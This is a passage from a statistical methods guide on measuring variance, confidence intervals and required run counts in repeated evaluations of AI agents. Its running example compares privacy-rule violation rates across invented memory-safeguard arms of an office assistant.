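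If the agent attempts one task $R$ times, its observed share of violations varies around $p_i$ with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/R$. If the task is itself a random draw from a larger population, $p_i$ varies as well, and the two variances add up to $\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w/R$. The benchmark score averages $N$ such tasks, which divides the variance by $N$:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{new tasks}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

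For the fixed-benchmark question, the tasks stay the same in every repetition, so differences between them add no uncertainty:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{fixed benchmark}} = \frac{\mu_w}{NR}$$

With five runs, the fixed-benchmark variance gives a standard error of 0.7 points, as before. For new tasks, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the 95% interval is about 5% to 15% instead of 8% to 12%. Names for the two parts of the variance differ between papers, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise.

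One run can give a valid standard error for new tasks (3.0 points in the example), because the verdicts on 100 different tasks reflect both the differences between tasks and the randomness of each attempt. But it cannot give one for the fixed benchmark, because a single attempt at a task doesn't show whether a violation was certain or bad luck. NIST found a corresponding error in its analysis of a science benchmark. The usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

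With repeated runs, researchers can estimate $\mu_w$ far more precisely from the verdicts on each task than from the few whole-run scores. Wang simulated five runs of 100 tasks, each with a chance of one half, and using the task verdicts made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller. The estimate improves because every task provides its own small measurement of randomness, while the run scores provide only five numbers.

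The shortcut works only if chance acts separately on each task. An agent with memory can violate this condition, because one bad note may cause violations on a dozen tasks in the same run. The runs then differ more than $\mu_w$ implies, and a standard error based on it is too small. The whole-run scores are safer for the two memory arms, provided that each run builds its own memory. If the standard deviation across runs is clearly larger than the task-by-task estimate, the episodes within a run probably share some source of error.

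### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses the same split as a proportion:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in single verdicts that comes from differences between tasks. At an ICC of 1, each task gets the same verdict in every run. At an ICC of 0, every task has the same chance of a violation. The agent without memory has an ICC of 0.065/0.090, or 0.72.

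Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation (ICC) for agents that search the web and answer questions, usually with 64 attempts per question. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. They calculated the ICC from task successes and failures, but the same arithmetic works for any yes-or-no outcome. They recommend reporting the ICC next to accuracy as a measure of consistency, and trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also rises.

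That rule can mislead, because the ICC depends on the tasks as well as the agent. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent. But from their published variances, the within-task variance works out to about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's result on an average question was harder to predict. GPT-5 had the higher ICC because it solved some questions reliably and others hardly ever, whereas GPT-4o failed nearly every question.

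The problem can be worse for safeguards. If a safeguard stops every violation on the seven tasks where the agent always broke the rule, and changes nothing else, the violation rate falls from 10% to 3%. The ICC also drops, from 0.72 to 0.14, because the tasks now differ much less, even though the agent's randomness on each task is no greater. Someone who required the ICC to rise would reject this very good safeguard. Reporting $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_b^2$ separately avoids this.

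Few runs also inflate the ICC unless the formula corrects for it. The observed violation shares differ between tasks partly by luck, so their variance is on average $\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w/R$, and estimating $\sigma_b^2$ requires subtracting the second term. Mustahsan and colleagues don't subtract it. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, they report an ICC of 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64, and the missing correction can account for a drop of about this size.

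### The pooling error

Treating the 500 episodes from five runs of 100 tasks as independent observations gives the wrong standard error for both the fixed benchmark and new tasks. In the example, this pooled standard error is $\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90/500}$, or 1.3 points. That is nearly twice the correct figure of 0.7 for the fixed benchmark, because pooling counts lasting differences between tasks as run-to-run noise. For new tasks, the correct figure is 2.6, and pooling gives about half of that because it treats five attempts at one task as five different tasks.

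Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size of this error in real data. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each, and the site's judge checked whether each of the 15,840 programs passed. Most of their analysis uses the more detailed prompt and leaves out two models whose settings were inconsistent. For the other 14, the pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for these 99 problems. GPT-4.1's pooled interval, for example, was 8.6 points wide, while the correct widths were 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for these 99.

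In simulations modeled on three of these systems, pooled 95% intervals contained the long-run score on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. They contained the long-run score on the fixed set at least 99.6% of the time, so they were far too wide for that purpose.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of attempts. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, with 53 questions and 64 attempts at each, this formula gives a 95% interval of 1.4 points on either side of the score. The interval in their results is 8.7 points on either side, which matches a calculation from the 53 question averages. The published interval is right for generalizing to new questions, so the recommended formula gives one about six times too narrow.

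The choice of interval determines how many models in a ranking can be told apart. Zhou and colleagues ranked all 16 models and compared each with its neighbor, using intervals for new problems. Of the 15 neighboring pairs, 12 were too close to separate at the 95% level. GPT-4.1 (59.6%) and GPT-4.1-mini (59.0%) could not be separated, and neither could the top three models.

### How much repetition can buy

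In the new-task formula, only the part $\mu_w/R$ shrinks as researchers add runs. Even infinitely many runs leave $\sigma_b^2/N$. Compared with a single run, repetition can therefore divide the variance by at most

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w}{\sigma_b^2} = 1 + \frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}$$

Zhou and colleagues call this factor, which equals 1 divided by the ICC, the variance ceiling. Across their 14 models it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Since the width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. There was little random variation for repetition to average out, because on average a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems.

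These figures come from single-turn coding at temperature 0.3, where models wrote one program per problem without tools or memory. Zhou and colleagues say that tool-using agents need separate treatment. A higher temperature would probably raise the ceiling. On CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests predicting what code does, Wang found that most of the noise came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from randomness in the answers at 0.8, while total noise stayed about the same. A benchmark with more tasks of middling difficulty would also have a higher ceiling. Miller works through a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ceiling is then 3, and four attempts per question halve the variance.

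Coding agents seem to lie between these cases. Bjarnason and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the ceiling, because the squared standard deviation across runs, multiplied by the 500 issues, approximates $\mu_w$. The ceiling is about 1.4 for Devstral-2 in the minimal harness and about 2 for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, with an ICC of 0.30, had a ceiling above 3. No such estimates exist here for violation rates, so a safeguard study has to measure its own.

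Bjarnason and colleagues urge researchers to make more runs, while Zhou and colleagues find that more runs help little. Both are right, because they answer different questions. Bjarnason and colleagues use the variation between runs on a fixed benchmark of 500 issues, where the uncertainty keeps falling toward zero as runs are added. Zhou and colleagues mostly ask about new problems. For the invented agent without memory, going from one run to 25 would reduce the standard error from 1.6 points to 0.3 for the fixed benchmark, but only from 3.0 to 2.6 for new tasks.

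There is a complication that favors repetition. The ceiling applies to the score of one agent, whereas a safeguard study needs the difference between two arms. When both arms attempt the same tasks, a task that tempts one into a violation often tempts the other too, and this shared difficulty cancels out. If $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two arms' long-run violation chances, the variance of the measured difference is

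$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\mu_{w,A} + \mu_{w,B}}{R}\right)$$

where $\mu_{w,A}$ and $\mu_{w,B}$ are the within-task variances of the arms. If the arms react similarly to each task, $\sigma_d^2$ is small and repetition removes most of the noise, even for new tasks. Wang compared many pairs of models and found this to be typical. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half of that from random answers. Repetition could then divide the variance of a difference by more than 5, compared with 1.34 for Zhou's median single score.

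Wang's data concern correct answers, and safeguards may behave differently. A memory safeguard might prevent many violations on the 15 tasks that involve patients with similar names and do nothing on the other 85. The effect would then vary greatly between tasks, so $\sigma_d^2$ would be large and more runs of the same tasks would do little to improve an estimate of the effect on new tasks.

### What the same mean can hide

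Two agents can have almost the same average pass rate but differ in how consistently they pass. In Zhou's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 54.1% of the problems on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 53.3%, but Claude passed 43.4% of them in all five runs and Gemini only 36.4%. Someone who needs a program to work every time would prefer Claude, despite its slightly lower average.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ succeed, each averaged over the tasks. With one attempt, both equal the mean success rate. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, and the gap between them shows how much success depends on luck.

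Researchers can estimate both from $m$ runs. For each task, they work out what share of the possible selections of $k$ runs contains at least one success, and what share contains only successes. Averaged over all tasks, the first share is pass@k and the second is pass^k. For a task with $c$ successes, the two shares are

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

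Suppose an agent succeeded in three of five runs on a task. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, nine include at least one success and three include only successes, so the task contributes 0.9 to pass@2 and 0.3 to pass^2.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a mean of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in the minimal harness was more consistent across runs relative to its mean, which was 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

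Pass@k is a fair measure when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one. Wang gives the example of one model that solves each problem in 10% of attempts and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average (50% against 10%), but with a reliable checker and enough attempts, the first solves every problem and the second still solves half.

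This kind of selection is rarely possible with violations. Once the assistant has emailed Patient A's details to Patient B, a clean second attempt doesn't undo the leak. The relevant quantity is the chance of at least one violation in $k$ attempts, which is 1 minus pass^k if "success" means keeping the rule. The table compares the invented no-memory agent with two others that have the same violation rate.

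| Chance of a violation | Mean rate | Standard deviation across runs | Tasks with at least one violation in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain on 10 tasks, zero on 90 | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Certain on 7, one in six on 18, zero on 75 | 10% | 1.6 points | about 18 |
| One in ten on all 100 tasks | 10% | 3.0 points | about 41 |

The agent with no variation between runs is no safer on average than the others, but its failures are easy to find and investigate because they always occur on the same ten tasks. The agent in the last row could leak information on any task. Five attempts at each task would expose violations on fewer than half of them, and the other 59 would look safe although they are just as risky as the rest.

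## How many runs a comparison needs

Five runs per arm were too few to show whether the invented assistant breaks the privacy rule more often with guarded memory than with no memory, and the experimenters could have predicted this. They can calculate how many runs a comparison needs from a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs and the smallest difference they want to detect.

### The planning formula

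Suppose experimenters run the same benchmark $n$ times in each of two arms, and the scores in both arms have a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two means then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. If the experimenters report a difference whenever the measured one is large enough, they may report one that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

Experimenters may report a difference between two arms when there is none. They usually set the probability of this error, $\alpha$, at 5%. To keep to it, they report only differences of more than $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ standard errors, where $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. For $\alpha$ = 5%, the threshold is 1.96 standard errors. The subscript uses $\alpha/2$ because chance can favor either arm.

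They may also miss a difference that exists. If the true difference is $\delta$, the probability of missing it is $\beta$, and the power is $1-\beta$, usually set at 80%. Measured differences scatter around $\delta$, and 80% of them exceed the threshold if $\delta$ lies $z_{1-\beta}$ = 0.84 standard errors above it. So $\delta$ has to equal both distances together:

$$\delta = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

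With the usual settings, the squared sum is 7.85 and the formula simplifies to about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs per arm. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, used this approximation for coding agents that improve a program for predicting flight delays. Switching to a larger model raised the score by 0.0091, with a standard deviation of 0.0104 between runs, so detecting that change takes about 21 runs per arm. Detecting a difference between two agents on the same model would take between 39 and 113 runs per arm.

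Because $\delta$ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. If the arms have different variances, the sum of those variances replaces $2\sigma^2$. In the invented example, the guarded and no-memory arms had variances of 7.5 and 2.5, so detecting a difference of 3 violations takes 10 × 7.85 / 9 = 8.7 runs, rounded up to 9.

Solving the formula for $\delta$ instead gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that a planned study would detect with the chosen power. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that a study can still detect a smaller effect but is less likely to. The minimum detectable effect is therefore not a significance threshold, though readers sometimes mistake it for one.

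### When σ is only an estimate

Bjarnason and colleagues used the formula to tell other researchers how many runs to make on their 500 coding issues. They took the smallest, median and largest standard deviations from their own experiment (0.7, 1.5 and 1.8 points). The table gives their figures for 80% power at the 5% level. The numbers in brackets are the runs needed when researchers have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs.

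| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 (9) | 36 (37) | 51 (52) |
| 2 points | 2 (4) | 9 (10) | 13 (14) |
| 5 points | 1 (2) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| 10 points | 1 (2) | 1 (2) | 1 (3) |

At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per arm, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Detecting the 2-point difference with 95% power takes 15 runs per arm.

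The derivation treats $\sigma$ as known, which is why the table can recommend a single run. One run per arm gives no estimate of $\sigma$, so researchers would have to take the value from another experiment. With a few runs they can estimate it, but the threshold must then come from the t distribution and is higher than 1.96. This correction matters most for very small studies. It raises 9 runs only to 10, but two runs per arm, the published figure for a 5-point difference at $\sigma$ = 1.5, have a power of only about 45% with the t threshold.

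The 9 runs for the hypothetical guarded and no-memory arms also increase to 10. With five runs per arm, the experimenters had 80% power to detect only differences of about 4.5 violations or more.

### Comparing the arms task by task

The calculation so far uses whole-run scores and applies to how the arms compare on a fixed set of tasks. When the question is how they would compare on new tasks, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty, but comparing the arms on each task separately removes much of it.

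Miller recommends taking the difference between the two arms' scores on each task, then computing the standard error from how much those differences vary across tasks. Treating the two arms as unrelated samples overstates the variance by $2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)/N$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the arms' long-run scores on a task and $N$ is the number of tasks. The covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard for both arms. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for the question scores of leading models on popular benchmarks. The scores of two arms built on the same model should usually be at least as strongly correlated, unless the safeguard changes the agent's behavior drastically.

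The invented agent without memory broke the rule one time in six on 18 of its tasks. Suppose guarded memory doubles that probability to one in three and changes nothing else, so the violation rate rises from 10% to 13%, and suppose chance acts separately on each task. With five runs per arm, the standard error of the difference for new tasks is 3.9 points unpaired and 1.3 points paired. The unpaired error is larger because it includes the variation between the 7 tasks where the agent always breaks the rule and the 75 where it never does, which is the same in both arms.

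The planning formula for new tasks follows from the paired variance:

$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\mu_{w,A}+\mu_{w,B}}{R}\right)$$

In the example, $\sigma_d^2$ (the variance across tasks of the true difference) is 0.0041, and the within-task variances of the two arms are 0.025 and 0.040. Detecting the 3-point difference takes 603 tasks with one run per arm, 150 with five and 93 with ten. The benchmark's 100 tasks are therefore enough with ten runs per arm.

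If a safeguard instead prevents violations on nine tasks where they were certain before and has no effect on the other 91, $\sigma_d^2$ is 0.082. Even with unlimited runs of each of the 100 tasks, the minimum detectable effect for new tasks would be 8 points.

Miller's example sets $\sigma_d^2$ to 1/9 for two models whose question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, but the paper's formula gives 1/12. With the correct value, detecting a 3-point difference takes 727 questions instead of the published 969, so the recommendation that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions is more cautious than it looks.

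Related tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the 100 office tasks came from ten patients with ten requests each, the experimenters would have to group the task differences by patient before computing the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping made the standard error of a model's score three times as large.

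When each arm makes only one run, only the tasks on which the arms get different verdicts help show which arm is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* uses this to plan comparisons of systems that answer questions about videos. If the arms disagree on a share $q$ of the $N$ tasks, the minimum detectable effect is about $2.8\sqrt{q/N}$. On 500 tasks, that is 2.8 points at 5% disagreement and 5.6 points at 20%. In the video experiments, a gain of 3.0 points between two systems that seldom disagreed was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points between two that often did.

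### Pairing runs

Researchers sometimes pair the runs, subtracting run 1 of one arm from run 1 of the other. This helps only if the two runs share a source of randomness. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested pairing in a simulated economy where the seed fixed everything random, from the starting conditions to how the simulated government learned its tax policy. Across 22 seeds, results with and without a basic income correlated at 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the paired 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval from the same runs was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

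When paired scores are uncorrelated, pairing leaves the variance unchanged. This is usual for agents on hosted models, including those in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's repeated runs, where no part of the code read the seed. Pairing such runs makes the comparison slightly less precise, because five differences leave fewer degrees of freedom for the t distribution than ten separate scores. Subtracting the invented no-memory counts from the guarded ones run by run gives 5, −1, 6, 0 and 5. The mean is still 3, but the 95% interval widens to between −1 and 7, and renumbering the runs would change the interval.

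Memory builds are a better basis for pairing. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 4.7 points between builds and 1.6 between tests of the same build. If guarded and unguarded memory share each build, and a bad build raises both violation rates equally, the variation between builds cancels out. With one test per build, the variance of the difference and the number of runs needed both fall by a factor of about ten. In practice the reduction will be smaller, since a good safeguard should help most with the worst builds.

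### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

For the fixed-benchmark question, the tasks are given and the whole budget goes to runs. For the new-task question, the experimenters can buy more tasks or more runs. Zhou and colleagues worked out the best split for the score of a single system. Suppose that writing and checking a new task costs $c_p$ and one episode costs $c_g$. A budget $B$ then pays for $N = B/(c_p + Rc_g)$ tasks with $R$ runs each. Substituting this into the new-task variance $(\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w/R)/N$ gives

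$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_b^2 c_p + \mu_w c_g + R\,\sigma_b^2 c_g + \frac{\mu_w c_p}{R}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on $R$. The first of them grows with more runs and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\, c_p}{\sigma_b^2\, c_g}}$$

For the invented agent without memory, $\mu_w$ is 0.025 and $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.065. If a new task costs 50 dollars and an episode costs 1 dollar, $R^*$ is $\sqrt{0.025 \times 50/0.065}$, or about 4.4.

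A safeguard study wants the difference between two arms, though, and this changes the answer. Each task now needs $2R$ episodes, $\sigma_d^2$ replaces $\sigma_b^2$, and the within-task variances of the arms add up:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{(\mu_{w,A}+\mu_{w,B})\, c_p}{\sigma_d^2 \cdot 2c_g}}$$

With the values for guarded memory and no memory, this is about 20. The table shows what 5,400 dollars would buy in each case.

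| Runs per arm | Tasks, one arm | Standard error of its score | Tasks, two arms | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 2.9 points | 103 | 2.6 points |
| 4 | 100 | 2.7 | 93 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 2.7 | 77 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 77 | 2.9 | 60 | 1.1 |

The interval's width changes little near the best number of runs, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough. Zhou and colleagues found the same for their programming problems, where five runs were the best choice if a new problem cost as much as 88 generated programs. Five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best split would if problems really cost ten times that much, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

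When new tasks take no effort to produce, one run per task is best. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves this for a program that automatically rewrites coding tasks without changing their meaning. Each run on a new variant averages out some of the agent's randomness and some of the differences between variants, whereas repeating a variant helps only with the agent's randomness. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) measured the effect of repeats on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that involves no agent. Asking each question three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls mainly for new questions and then for new prompt wordings.

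An agent with memory stores fewer notes over 60 tasks than over 100, so shortening the benchmark also changes the memory being tested. Experimenters should decide how much history the agent will have before they vary the number of scored tasks.

Differences between memory builds also limit precision, as differences between revised harnesses did in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026). In that study, a model rewrote the harness it ran in, in 27 independent series of revisions. The change in score had a standard deviation of 11.92 points across the series, so the study had 80% power only to detect average changes of at least 6.4 to 6.7 points. Testing every harness an unlimited number of times would have lowered this minimum to 5.9 points under one assumption about the noise in each test, and to 2.1 under another.

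### From a pilot to a plan

Before the main study, the experimenters need to estimate the variances, which they can do with a pilot of two or three complete runs per arm, in which each memory run builds its own memory. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of this size and show that two runs are enough to roughly estimate the variance components from the verdicts on individual tasks. For the invented agent without memory, three runs would give the within-task variance with a typical error of 28%, while the three whole-run scores would give the run-to-run variance with a typical error of 100%.

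In the memory arms, where errors can spread between tasks, the experimenters have to rely on the few whole-run scores and allow for how imprecise they are. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they use a small trial to plan a large one. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* simulated 10,000 pilots of each size and found that small pilots vary widely and tend to underestimate the standard deviation, so a study planned from one will often be too small. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), on agents trained by trial and error, therefore recommends at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than many safeguard studies could manage for the main experiment.

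A less demanding remedy is to plan with a pessimistic value for the variance. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* (Whitehead, Julious and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that replaces the pilot's variance with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval. The main study then has the intended power in at least 80% of cases. For two arms, the method multiplies the variance by about 4.5 after two pilot runs per arm, 2.4 after three and 1.7 after five, so a third pilot run is clearly worthwhile. If the first three runs in the invented table had been the pilot, the variances would have been 1.0 without memory and 9.3 with guarded memory. Detecting a difference of 3 violations would then take 10 runs per arm with the uncorrected variances and 22 with the correction.

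The next step is to set $\delta$, the smallest difference that would change a decision. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise this because chance exaggerates the gaps that stand out in a set of results. The pilot's estimate of the effect is a poor substitute. *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* reports a simulation of 20 pilots of one medical treatment, in which a plausible rule for going ahead would have stopped the main trial after nine of them. For the office assistant, the practice might decide that it could accept 2 extra leaks per 100 requests in return for the benefits of memory, but not 3, which would make $\delta$ 3 regardless of the pilot's results.

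Three arms allow three comparisons, and each one adds to the risk of a false positive. Dividing $\alpha$ by three keeps the overall risk at 5% but raises the number of runs needed by about a third. Experimenters can avoid the extra runs by naming one comparison as the main one. For larger sets of arms, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to any number of systems and adds the correction for multiple comparisons.

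Before the main runs begin, the experimenters should write down the main comparison, $\delta$, the number of runs, the analysis, and how they will score episodes that crash. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep adding runs until the difference becomes significant, which raises the chance of a false positive well above 5%. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a study of agents that search for documents before they answer, is a good example. It fixed the configurations, the questions, the main contrast and a budget of 34.35 million tokens in advance, and it scored planned episodes that failed as zero.

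*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) shows that a study can combine pilot runs with later runs without bias if it fixes the pilot runs' weight beforehand. It also assigns the later attempts mainly to tasks whose outcomes varied in the pilot, since repeating a task that always ends the same way doesn't make a fixed-benchmark score more precise. This allocation would suit the no-memory arm, where each episode is independent. But an agent that builds its memory as it works can't skip the other tasks without changing what it remembers.

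### When a few runs are enough

Ten or twenty runs of every arm can cost more than a small research group can afford. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the end. Their table also shows that large differences need few runs. At their median standard deviation, two runs per arm detect a 10-point difference with 89% power, even with the t correction.

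The invented safeguard lowered violations from 22 to 13 per 100 tasks. Given the spread of those two arms, four runs of each are enough to detect a difference of 9 on the fixed benchmark. Showing that unguarded memory leads to 12 more violations than no memory takes three runs of each. Testing whether guarded memory is as safe as no memory takes the most runs, because the difference that matters there is small. A group with little money could run the unguarded arm four times and spend the rest of its budget on the other two arms.

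Testing the code is enough to show, without repeated runs, that a guardrail written in ordinary code, like those in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, prevents a violation. Repeated runs are still necessary to find out whether the agent completes fewer tasks with the guardrail. A harm that occurs once in a thousand episodes needs a different calculation, because the normal approximation behind the formula fails.

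The number of runs needed also depends on the study's purpose. Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 9 runs per configuration to measure the variation itself on reasoning problems. They did 30, which brought the typical 95% interval below two percentage points. A developer who only wants to know whether a new memory filter is obviously broken can read the transcripts from one run.

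If the budget allows five runs per arm and the smallest difference that matters is 2 violations per 100 tasks, the comparison of guarded memory with no memory has a power of about 24%. The experimenters would miss a real difference of that size about three times out of four. They can learn this from a pilot before doing the rest of the runs.

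## What goes wrong with three or five runs

Many studies stop after three or five runs because each run takes time and money. With so few runs, the estimate of the mean is rough, and the estimate of its uncertainty is even rougher.

### The spread is also an estimate

Researchers judge the precision of a mean from the standard deviation $s$ of the runs, but $s$ itself varies from one set of runs to the next. If run scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation $\sigma$ is

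$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of runs and $\chi^2_q$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom stays below with probability $q$. The table gives this interval for several numbers of runs, along with the half-width of the 95% interval for the mean.

| Runs | 95% interval for σ | 95% interval for the mean |
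|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | ± 2.48s |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | ± 1.24s |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | ± 0.72s |
| 20 | 0.76s to 1.5s | ± 0.47s |

The invented office assistant without memory committed 8, 10 and 9 violations in its first three runs, a sample standard deviation ($s$) of 1.0. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3. At 0.5 the agent is almost perfectly repeatable, while at 6.3 its next run could easily have 2 violations or 18. With all five runs, $s$ is 1.6 and the range for the true standard deviation is 0.9 to 4.5.

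Small samples also tend to make agents look steadier than they are. With three runs, $s$ falls below $\sigma$ 63% of the time, and below half of $\sigma$ 22% of the time, so three close scores are weak evidence that an agent is consistent. *How Many Random Seeds?* shows that if a pilot of five runs underestimates $\sigma$ by 40%, which happens about one time in six, researchers will plan 7 runs per arm for a comparison that needs 17.

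Comparing the spreads of two arms is harder still. Unguarded memory had a standard deviation of 3.4 and no memory 1.6, but two arms with the same $\sigma$ would show a gap at least this large 17% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that memory makes the assistant less predictable. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, one standard deviation has to be 3.1 times the other with five runs per arm, and 6.2 times with three.

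Some researchers calculate 95% confidence intervals using 1.96 standard errors whatever the number of runs, instead of the larger t multiplier. These intervals contain the long-run mean 81% of the time with three runs and 88% with five.

Another common shortcut is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed runs, with repetition, and takes the interval from the means of those samples. These means always fall within the range of the observed scores. With three runs from a symmetric distribution, the long-run mean lies outside that range a quarter of the time, so a simple bootstrap interval contains it at most 75% of the time.

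### Comparing the invented arms

The intervals for differences between the invented arms use Welch's method, which doesn't assume that both arms vary equally. For arms with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs, it uses a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are

$$\nu \approx \frac{\left(s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1} + \dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}}$$

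When one arm varies much more than the other, $\nu$ is close to $n-1$ for the more variable arm, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from that arm.

| Difference in violations per 100 tasks | First three runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded minus unguarded | −11.0 (−18.5 to −3.5) | −9.0 (−13.5 to −4.5) |
| Unguarded minus no memory | 14.3 (6.4 to 22.3) | 12.0 (7.8 to 16.2) |
| Guarded minus no memory | 3.3 (−3.5 to 10.1) | 3.0 (−0.4 to 6.4) |

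Three runs were enough to show that the safeguard reduces violations on these tasks, but the reduction could be as small as 4 per hundred tasks or as large as 18. Two more runs per arm narrowed that interval from 15 violations wide to 9. Neither three nor five runs settled whether guarded memory is as safe as no memory. After three runs, guarded memory might lead to ten more violations per hundred tasks than no memory, or it might be safer.

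### P-values that cannot be small

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the arms are equal. A permutation test calculates it without assuming a normal distribution. If the arms are equal, it doesn't matter which runs carry which arm's label, so the researcher recomputes the difference for every possible assignment of labels. The p-value is the fraction of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

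There are 20 ways to divide six runs into a guarded group and an unguarded group of three each. Even if every guarded run beats every unguarded one, that division and its reverse are equally extreme, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per arm the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029, and with five it is 2/252, or 0.008.

The first three guarded runs had 13, 9 and 15 violations, and the first three unguarded runs had 20, 27 and 23. The groups don't overlap, but the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.10. Welch's interval for the same six runs excludes zero. The results differ because Welch's method gains power by assuming that scores are roughly normal, which can't be confirmed from six runs. With all five runs per arm, the groups still don't overlap, and the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.008.

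Pairing the runs brings back the limit on how small the p-value can be. A sign-flip test takes the difference within each pair and calculates how often random signs would give an average at least as large. Five pairs allow 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test therefore can't reach the 5% level, even though guarded memory had fewer violations than unguarded memory in all five numbered pairs. Rank tests on run scores, such as the Wilcoxon tests, have the same minimum p-values. A researcher can avoid these minimums by testing differences between tasks, but that usually answers the new-task question.

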